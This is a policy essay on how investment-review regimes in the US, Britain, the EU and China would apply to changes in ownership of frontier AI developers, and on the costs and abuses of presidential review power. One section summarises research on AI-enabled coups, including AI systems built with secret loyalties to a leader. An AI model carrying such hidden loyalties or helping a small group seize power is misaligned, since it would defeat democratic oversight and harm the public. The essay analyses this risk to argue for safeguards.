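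One weakness in the argument is that there is no public sign that Fable or Mythos went through the interagency process for identifying emerging technologies. The letter's other legal basis concerned military-intelligence uses in certain countries, and a restriction on particular uses does not by itself make a product a critical technology.

The department lifted the restriction on June 30, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Model weights as such therefore do not appear to be a critical technology as of December 2026. Another letter could change that overnight for a single company. Such letters are confidential, so an investor might not know that it had to file.

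A developer can still be sensitive for other reasons. It may hold other controlled technology, such as chip designs, or run a version of its model built for the military. People tell chatbots about their health and finances, so a developer with many millions of users probably holds enough sensitive personal data to qualify. CFIUS could then review a small stake that came with special rights, but the investor would not have to report it under the export test.

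### Six ways a developer could change hands

The table shows how the four systems would apply to an American developer that does research in Britain and the European Union. The EU column uses the rules that apply from January 2028. Until then, each member state's existing law applies.

| Change | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An allied company buys control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a Chinese link |
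| A Gulf fund buys a small stake with no special rights | No | No | No | No |
| The same fund also gets technical information | Probably | Only with material influence | Only with effective influence | No |
| An adversary-linked investor buys through a fund | Depends on its rights | Depends on its influence | Depends on its influence | Only with a Chinese link |
| An American company takes over | No | Yes | Yes | Only with a Chinese link |
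| The founders die or leave | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| A rival licenses the technology and hires the staff | Only if a foreign rival acquires a business | Yes, for the licence | Usually not | Only with a Chinese link |

Where review applies, the American president, a British minister, the government of an EU member state or China's review office makes the final decision. Each can block a deal, attach conditions or order the buyer to undo it, though in the United States, conditions normally come from an agreement with CFIUS.

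Suppose an electronics group from Japan, a US ally, agreed to buy Anthropic with the support of its founders and directors. CFIUS could review the whole deal, and would mainly have to decide whether conditions could keep the technology secure. The committee might require the model weights to stay on American servers, bar the parent company's engineers from accessing them, and reserve computing capacity for the US government.

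Such conditions would be harder to enforce than a promise to keep a steel mill open. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and an engineer can remember a training method. The president might therefore prefer to block the sale, or ask for a veto over company decisions, as at U.S. Steel.

The Japanese group would also need clearance in Europe. In Britain, the government could call in the deal for review if the developer sold to customers there. In the EU, mandatory review would depend on whether a subsidiary in a member state researched or developed the models; a sales office alone would not be enough. A refusal in one country would directly affect only the business there, but it could end the whole deal, as the American order did with Grand Chip's offer for Aixtron.

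China's investment review would normally have no basis to intervene, though the Manus case suggests it could if the developer's code or founding team had come from China. China's competition authority might also need to approve the purchase if the companies had enough sales there.

A foreign company that wanted control of a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek would probably need clearance from the Chinese government, and an American buyer would also have to consider US limits on investing in Chinese AI.

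A Gulf fund that buys 3 percent of Anthropic on the stock market gets the same information as everyone else, so CFIUS could not review the purchase. CFIUS could probably review the stake if Anthropic also agreed to give the fund unpublished details of its training methods. Ordinary financial reports don't count as technical information, even if they are confidential.

The difficult cases lie between these two. An investor might see a demonstration of an unreleased model, or hear in advance how much computing power the next one will need. An investor would probably learn little about how the model works from a demonstration alone, while a rival developer might learn a lot from detailed test results. MGX invests in several competing developers, so even modest information from each could be useful when combined.

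A stake this small would fall well below the 25 percent thresholds in the American filing rule for government-backed investors and in Britain's mandatory rules.

A Chinese company could invest in an American fund that then buys shares in a developer. CFIUS could review the Chinese company's indirect stake if it gave the company access to the developer's technical information or a say in its decisions. Otherwise, CFIUS would usually treat the purchase as an American investment.

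Officials would first have to find the Chinese stake. Shareholders in a listed American company must generally identify themselves once they own more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. At Anthropic, 5 percent of the Class A shares would be worth around $46 billion at the offering price. Large fund managers also publish their holdings every quarter, but they don't usually name the investors in their funds.

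If the committee found such a stake and saw a risk, the president could order a sale. Selling listed shares is far easier than selling a business like Jupiter Systems, so the investor could probably comply quickly, but it would keep anything it had already learned. The 2024 TikTok law would add little to the president's power, because most chatbots probably fall outside it.

If Amazon bought Anthropic, CFIUS could not review the purchase because Amazon is not a foreign person. A British minister could still call it in on security grounds, and an EU member state such as France could do the same by treating Amazon as a foreign investor in Anthropic's European business.

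British and EU authorities would have trouble stopping Amazon from buying Anthropic. A British order could require safeguards for British customers or the sale of a British research lab, but ministers could hardly make Amazon return Anthropic's American assets. Amazon might also close an office in Britain or the EU rather than accept the conditions.

If five of Anthropic's seven founders left, the Class F share would lapse after 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the three general directors, and the trust would still elect the other four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The trustees would gain power, since the founders could no longer join the employees in overruling them.

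Investment review would probably not apply, because nobody would have bought anything. The fund with 20 percent of Class A would have its general votes doubled. CFIUS might argue that this changed the fund's rights, but the fund still could not choose most of the board. A founder's heirs, some of whom might be foreign, could inherit ordinary shares. They could also inherit a place in the founders' company if its rules allowed it.

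Control would shift differently at OpenAI, where the foundation's power over the board does not depend on a founder staying. At SpaceX, Musk's death would make his estate and heirs far more important. If a foreign heir received enough voting shares to control the company, CFIUS might have a case to review, even without a sale.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company. A rival can get much of what it wants from a developer this way without buying its shares.

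CFIUS has no general power over licences or hiring. If a foreign rival took nearly all the staff, the code and the customers, the committee could argue that it had in effect acquired an American business. The argument would be weaker if the rival took only 30 leading researchers and a non-exclusive licence. If the rival were American, CFIUS would have no role.

British ministers can do more, because they can call in for review a licence for source code or algorithms with a close enough connection to Britain. They could block the use of the code, but the Act does not let them stop researchers from changing jobs. In 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that it could review Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection as a merger, and then cleared the arrangement.

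The American government could use an export control letter to stop a foreign rival from receiving the weights. It would have more difficulty restricting the general knowledge of a researcher the rival hired, and knowing which training methods work may be worth nearly as much as a copy of last year's frontier model.

### The gap for American buyers

American investment review does not cover a change of control when everyone involved is American. The president could stop a Singaporean company from buying a frontier developer because it might cut safety research, but could not use the same law against an American company that announced the same cuts. CFIUS would also have no power over an American billionaire who wanted a model for political surveillance.

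The objection that Freshfields raised in the Broadcom case matters more for frontier AI developers. Many of the possible harms from a powerful model, such as an accident or misuse by its owner, do not depend on the owner's nationality. Foreign ownership adds some dangers, because a foreign government may be able to pressure the owner or obtain the weights. Those dangers justify a special rule for foreign buyers, but they don't explain why no security agency should review domestic ones.

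Antitrust law covers part of the gap. Companies must report large mergers to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before closing, and either agency can ask a court to block a merger that may substantially reduce competition. The agencies would have a serious case against Google buying all of Anthropic, since the two compete directly, but little basis for objecting to an oil company or a wealthy individual with no AI business, even if the buyer's safety plans were poor.

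Under security clearance rules, a company that does classified work must report changes in its ownership and senior management, and the government can suspend its clearance if it doesn't trust the new arrangements. The company would then lose its classified contracts, but the sale could still go ahead.

That threat matters more for some developers than for others. SpaceX launches military satellites and would have a lot to lose. Anthropic has less to lose, because the Defense Department cut ties with it in early 2026 and announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models. When the government stopped being a customer, it gave up some of its influence over a future owner.

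The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could also challenge a deal in which OpenAI's foundation gave up its power over the company's board. They would consider whether the foundation was keeping to its charitable purpose. They have no similar role at xAI.

The June restriction showed that the federal government can also act against a developer without reviewing its ownership. An American buyer would inherit this risk, and a president could threaten another letter to influence a sale. This would be a crude substitute for review because the law concerns exports, the government need not publish the letter, and the order to Anthropic took a product away from American users whom the department had not meant to restrict.

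Rozenshtein wants Congress to set clear standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Such a law would apply whenever someone wanted to release a dangerous model, regardless of who owned the developer, whether its founders had left or whether its staff had moved to a rival.

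A law about releases would not cover an owner who kept the strongest model for private use. Congress could address this by requiring notice whenever anyone, foreign or American, gains the power to choose most of a frontier developer's directors or to decide who can use its weights. Britain already reviews domestic buyers, though its law is also built around acquisitions. An American law built the same way would cover Amazon buying Anthropic, but not the gradual replacement of the trustees who elect Anthropic's board.

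## Who gains power from ownership review

Congress could require American buyers to seek approval too, but the president would then have a say in many more sales. Whether that would be better depends on how well presidents use the power they already have over foreign buyers, and on who else could restrain a developer's founders.

### The case for presidential discretion

Supporters of review argue that some foreign owners could do harm. *Naive No More* (Bauerle Danzman and Meunier, 2023) describes an investor that buys a company with advanced technology, moves its technology to the investor's home country and then liquidates the company. The owner of an energy network could cut supplies during a conflict, and the owner of a dating app could give its government material to use against particular people.

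*Who Can Control Our Firms?* (Adão and Kooi, 2026) makes an economic argument for regulating foreign ownership. It argues that companies choose their owners without considering how the choice affects governments' bargaining in a crisis. The sellers receive the buyer's money, but the whole country suffers if a rival government can later threaten its supplies, as China did through Nexperia's factory.

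These arguments support having a review, but defenders need separate reasons for giving the president the final decision, and they cite secrecy and elections. Some evidence about a buyer comes from intelligence that officials cannot show in open court, and judges have little experience weighing it. Voters can also remove a president who blocks useful investment or lets a dangerous buyer through. Walters, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls a robust review system "more important now than ever" because Beijing is extending its own oversight of investment abroad.

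The argument about intelligence is the stronger of the two, although American judges read classified evidence in private in other cases. Elections are a weak check because voters can't easily hold a president responsible for deals that companies quietly abandoned, or judge an order whose main reasons are classified.

### Broader grounds and suspected abuse

Eichensehr and Hwang (2023), in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions*, argue that governments now intervene in more deals because they increasingly treat economic strength as part of national security. One of their examples is Magnachip, a South Korean chipmaker that a Chinese private equity firm agreed to buy for $1.4 billion in 2021. Magnachip did all its manufacturing and research abroad and had no employees or sales operations in the United States. CFIUS apparently claimed jurisdiction because the company was registered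 in Delaware and its stock was listed in New York. The companies abandoned the deal that December, after learning that CFIUS would not clear it.

Eichensehr and Hwang point out that executive officials face "only imperfect ex post judicial review", but decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad. People disagree about what national security requires, and governments keep many of their reasons secret, so outsiders have no clear way to measure success.

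Takiguchi (2026), in *Economic Security as National Security*, is more openly critical and suspects political motives in several cases. The American military needs only about 3 percent of the steel the country produces, so it is hard to see how Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel threatened defence. Takiguchi also notes that Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but opposed the bill that became the 2024 law. Trump argued that the bill would help Meta, which had banned him from Facebook after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

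These examples suggest that a president's position on a deal can depend on an election or a grievance, but they are a few famous cases among many. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* (Capkun and Grazioli, 2024) covers 23 foreign bids for listed American companies that failed because of security review between 2008 and 2019. The buyer was Chinese in 21 of them, which suggests that officials usually follow a consistent view of which country is dangerous, whether or not that view is right in every case.

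Hrishi Hari, a lawyer at Dechert, likewise told MLex (2026) that the committee is "generally more predictable than people assume". The targets are harder to predict than the buyers, since about half of the blocked deals fell outside the government's list of critical industries, according to Capkun and Grazioli.

The public record can rarely settle an individual dispute. After Trump blocked the sale of Lattice, its chief executive, Darin Billerbeck, said that "it ended up being a political decision". He had wanted the sale, so he was not neutral, but the public cannot check his claim against the government's classified evidence.

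### What review prevents

The best evidence for a real threat concerns foreign investors who learn from American start-ups. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) summarises research by Akcigit and colleagues on foreign companies that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. After an investment, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country, and the investor became more likely to cite the start-up's patents. The effect was two to three times as large as average for investments by Chinese companies.

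Paine's own research compares American and Chinese biotech start-ups that worked on similar treatments and shared Chinese investors. Before the 2018 reform, when the American companies made progress, the Chinese ones tended to make progress too. Afterwards the link weakened, and the Chinese companies fell further behind. This suggests that the reform slowed the transfer of knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the reform averted a threat, because a Chinese company that learns to make a better drug may be a commercial rival without being a military danger.

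Paine and colleagues also describe Kateeva, an American company that scientists from MIT founded in 2008. It developed a printer for making the screens used in expensive phones and televisions. American venture funds were reluctant to pay for its factories, so in 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display manufacturers. Over the next few years, senior engineers left and some of the production and intellectual property appeared to move to China.

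A stricter review might have kept the technology out of Chinese hands. It might also have left Kateeva short of money to expand, because the company had few other sources of funding in the United States.

### What review costs

In a 2020 article from SMU, a university in Texas, the finance scholar Darius Miller complained that "we never talk about the cost to shareholders." He asked whether stopping the Chinese payments company Ant Financial from buying MoneyGram, an American money transfer business, had improved national security. He and two colleagues estimated the total cost to shareholders in the billions of dollars.

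To measure how the 2007 reform affected takeovers, researchers used data from 1990 to 2016 to compare listed American companies in 61 industries that the committee treated as critical with those in other industries. After the reform, the yearly chance of a foreign takeover fell by about half a percentage point more in the critical industries than elsewhere. That is a large change, because the average company's chance of a takeover in any year was 2.1 percent. The decline was greatest among companies with many patents.

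The reform took effect during the financial crisis, which might itself have kept foreign buyers away. But takeovers by American buyers in the critical industries showed no similar change, so a general collapse in deals probably doesn't explain the result. American buyers therefore also did not replace the missing foreign ones.

Other countries have seen a similar decline. Between 2007 and 2022, adding a sector to a country's review system reduced the number of cross-border acquisitions in that sector by an estimated 12 to 16 percent.

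A blocked deal may also affect companies outside it. Capkun and Grazioli found that after the committee stopped a purchase, other companies in the target's industry cut their investment by about 20 percent. The cuts were larger at companies that already had trouble raising money, which fits the idea that they had lost a source of finance. But most of the blocked buyers were Chinese and many of the targets were technology companies, so tariffs and export controls may account for part of the fall.

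Start-ups also lost funding after the 2018 reform. Chinese venture capital firms funded about 39 percent fewer American start-ups in the industries with mandatory filing than in comparable ones, according to Paine and colleagues. The total number of start-ups that received venture funding in those industries fell by 10 percent.

Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds before the reform, so their withdrawal would explain a decline of roughly 4 percent. The rest of the decline probably came from American investors who lost their Chinese partners. American funds that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment at home by about 29 percent relative to their investment abroad.

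Whether the protection is worth this cost depends on the security cost of losing knowledge to foreign investors, which nobody has measured. Akcigit and colleagues built a model that weighs the money foreign companies bring to start-ups against the knowledge they take away. In the model, higher barriers to foreign corporate investors are better if the security cost is as high as 2.3 percent of GDP, a figure based on past American spending on nuclear deterrence, while lower barriers are better if the cost is more modest.

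### Gainers and losers

**The president** gains the most. The power to veto a deal gives the president leverage even without issuing an order, as the golden share at U.S. Steel shows. Hari told MLex that the White House now combines investment review with other tools, such as tariffs and export controls. A foreign company seeking clearance may therefore also have to bargain over a trade dispute or a new factory.

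The agencies on the committee have most of their influence in cases that never reach the president, because companies usually accept their terms or withdraw. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of reviews grew by 55 percent while staffing grew by 11 percent (Westbrook 2019, *Securing the Nation or Entrenching the Board?*). Officials with too many cases may delay a decision or impose broad conditions because they have no time to investigate a narrower remedy.

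**Congress** can push for more review, but it has trouble restraining a president. In 2022, the Treasury decided that the committee had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's land purchase near an Air Force base in North Dakota. According to the Congressional Research Service, this contributed to a series of bills that would extend the committee's powers, and the Treasury has since brought land near more bases under review. Lawmakers had much less success restraining Trump when he suspended the TikTok deadline they had set.

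Courts have lost influence as more business disputes have become security cases, because in those cases judges can review the procedure but not the president's findings. Eichensehr and Hwang see early signs that judges may become less deferential. A judge who trusts the president's assessment of a spying risk may be more sceptical of a claim that a steel company's market share is a security matter.

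**American buyers** could benefit when foreign bidders drop out, because a seller with fewer offers may accept a lower price. But the study of the 2007 reform found no general increase in American takeovers. The gains probably go to buyers whom officials favour, such as the investors in the TikTok joint venture.

Funds from allied states gain when the government keeps Chinese money out, because start-ups then have fewer sources of funding. But these funds must accept questions about their other investments. Hari gives the example of a foreign investor that wants a small, passive stake in an American chipmaker but has also built a major position in China's semiconductor industry. The American stake might look harmless until officials consider the two together.

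**Rival governments** lose a way to obtain technology but gain a precedent for blocking American investors. Allies may use it too. Walters reports that Japan passed a law in May 2026 to review more kinds of foreign investment, including indirect stakes. Eichensehr and Hwang ask whether countries that set up review systems with American encouragement will use them against American companies. Some evidence suggests this is happening, since American buyers account for part of the worldwide decline in acquisitions in newly reviewed sectors.

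### Protection from shareholders, dependence on the government

Managers of the target company can also gain power. A poison pill is a takeover defence that makes a hostile bid too expensive by letting shareholders other than the bidder buy new shares cheaply. American state courts can strike one down if directors use it to keep their jobs. Westbrook calls CFIUS review a "super poison pill" because directors can ask for it, as Qualcomm's did, and courts have little power over a prohibition that follows.

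Several researchers have tested whether managers with this protection run their companies worse. Godsell reports in the *Review of Accounting Studies* that inefficient investment rose at American companies in security-related industries after the 2007 reform. *In the name of national security* (Shi and Li, 2023) found that protected companies produced less innovation for what they spent on research. The effect was weaker where committed institutional investors and financial analysts closely monitored managers.

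Frattaroli (2019), in *Does Protectionist Anti-Takeover Legislation Lead to Managerial Entrenchment?*, found a different result in France. A 2014 decree let the government veto foreign takeovers in five sectors, including energy and transport. Together, the five sectors contained about 30 percent of listed French companies. Takeovers became less common and the companies' shares lost value. But managers did not pay out less to shareholders, spend more on acquisitions or hire more staff, and the companies performed as well as before. Frattaroli suggests that the shares fell because shareholders became less likely to receive a generous takeover offer.

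The two American studies examine the same law, so they confirm each other less than studies of separate laws would. There is good evidence that review makes takeovers less likely, but only mixed evidence that it makes managers worse at their jobs.

Founders of frontier AI developers often do not need this protection. Anthropic's founders and Elon Musk already have enough votes to defeat a hostile bidder, foreign or domestic. A veto over buyers would matter more to a founder who had given up those votes and faced a foreign bid that most shareholders wanted to accept.

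Yet the same veto makes founders depend on the government whenever they need foreign money. Suppose a developer wants $20 billion for data centres, and a Gulf fund offers it in return for technical information and a board seat. If the committee blocks the deal, the founders must look for another investor, perhaps an American supplier that already has too much influence over them. Officials know this and can ask for concessions. The founders also have a reason to please the White House on other matters long before they file. A founder who hopes to sell the company to a foreign buyer is in much the same position.

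Ownership review is probably not the main source of this dependence today. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that the administration chooses which organisations may use certain new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House calls the programme voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that. A developer that needs the government's consent to serve its customers is already under pressure, even if it never seeks foreign investment.

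### A head of state's hold over AI developers

This dependence could become much more dangerous as AI improves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Today a ruler needs soldiers and civil servants, some of whom may refuse an illegal order. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and cyber attacks could replace many of these people.

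"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. Leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into an AI system, or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. A president with a compliant developer could bring about any of these more easily. Ownership review could help a president get that compliance, either by blocking an independent-minded buyer and approving a loyal one, or by making the founders cooperate in return for permission to raise money.

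No public evidence shows that a president has used the power for this purpose. The law bars CFIUS from forcing a sale when everyone involved is American. The proposal to review domestic buyers would remove that limit, so it needs stronger safeguards than a rule that applies only to foreigners.

Taking the power away from presidents would solve only part of the problem. The paper also lists leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to attempt such a coup. A founder whom shareholders can't remove could misuse a model without the government's help, and a buyer might want to acquire the company to do the same. The argument therefore supports a system in which neither the president nor the founder can decide alone who controls a developer.

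### Possible safeguards

Eichensehr and Hwang want governments to explain more openly what they mean by national security and which deals worry them. They welcome a 2022 order in which Biden listed risks such as weak supply chains and the exposure of personal data. Specialist lawyers already knew that the committee considered these risks, and they can sell such knowledge to clients, so publishing it mainly helps companies that rarely file or can't afford the best advice.

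Publishing reasons for individual decisions would do more to expose abuse, and Britain already publishes brief ones with its final orders. Brief reasons may be too vague to challenge, but detailed ones could endanger an intelligence source or show the next buyer what to hide.

**Reports to Congress** can include classified evidence. Lawmakers already receive an annual report and can request briefings on cleared deals. They could also demand details of every deal companies abandoned over security concerns, and of anything the government received in return for clearance. This would require few resources, but it could make the process more political. Members of Congress face elections and want to protect local employers, and they have often pressed the committee to be stricter.

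Takiguchi would let courts examine the substance of a president's decision. Congress would have to delete the clause that bars review and also state in the statute that judges may set aside an order when the president exceeds or abuses the power. The explicit statement is needed because the Supreme Court has separately protected presidential decisions from many ordinary legal challenges. Takiguchi would model the new review on economic sanctions cases, in which courts already examine some national security decisions.

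The main drawback would be delay. A bidder's financing may run out before a court rules, so this remedy would help an owner facing a forced sale more than a company that still hopes to buy. Judges might also defer to the government so heavily, as the High Court did in LetterOne's case, that few results would change. Even then, having to prepare a record that a judge could test might discourage officials from issuing the weakest orders.

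Fixed criteria would make decisions easier to predict. Financier Worldwide's *What national security review can learn from merger control* warns that a broad idea of security brings more and more deals under review. In merger cases, companies can study earlier decisions and court rulings, which CFIUS's confidential process rarely provides. Westbrook suggests that CFIUS could also learn from state courts' experience with hostile bids and ask why a company's directors want a review. This would help expose self-serving requests, though directors who want to save their jobs may still be right that the buyer is a security risk.

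Buyers can design deals to avoid precise rules. Such rules are especially hard to write for AI because, as Paine and colleagues note, the same methods can serve both consumer products and weapons. A narrow definition may miss a dangerous technology, while a broad one would cover much of the economy.

A time limit would be simpler. Eichensehr and Hwang mention Britain's five-year limit as a possible model. It would give owners more certainty but would also protect a hostile owner who went unnoticed for long enough. A five-year limit might not have helped Suirui, because CFIUS asked for a filing about four years after the purchase.

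Congress could also **ban the government from taking payments or shares in return for clearing a deal**, with exceptions for ordinary filing fees and penalties. Presidents would then have less reason to hold up a deal to raise money. The ban would have to cover the 2024 TikTok law as well as CFIUS, because a ban covering only CFIUS would not have prevented the fee reported in the TikTok case.

Golden shares are a harder problem because they can enforce a promise effectively. Congress could allow them only when they address a stated security risk and expire on a fixed date. At U.S. Steel, such a rule might have permitted a veto over closing mills, but probably not one over employees' pay. However, the government would lose its veto on the expiry date even if the foreign owner were still a risk.

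A president could still ask for something the ban didn't mention, such as a new factory in an important state. The buyer and seller would be unlikely to complain once they had approval. Congress would therefore need to give someone else the right to sue, perhaps a losing bidder such as Frank McCourt's group in the TikTok case. Losing bidders might then sue to delay rivals' deals, including lawful ones.
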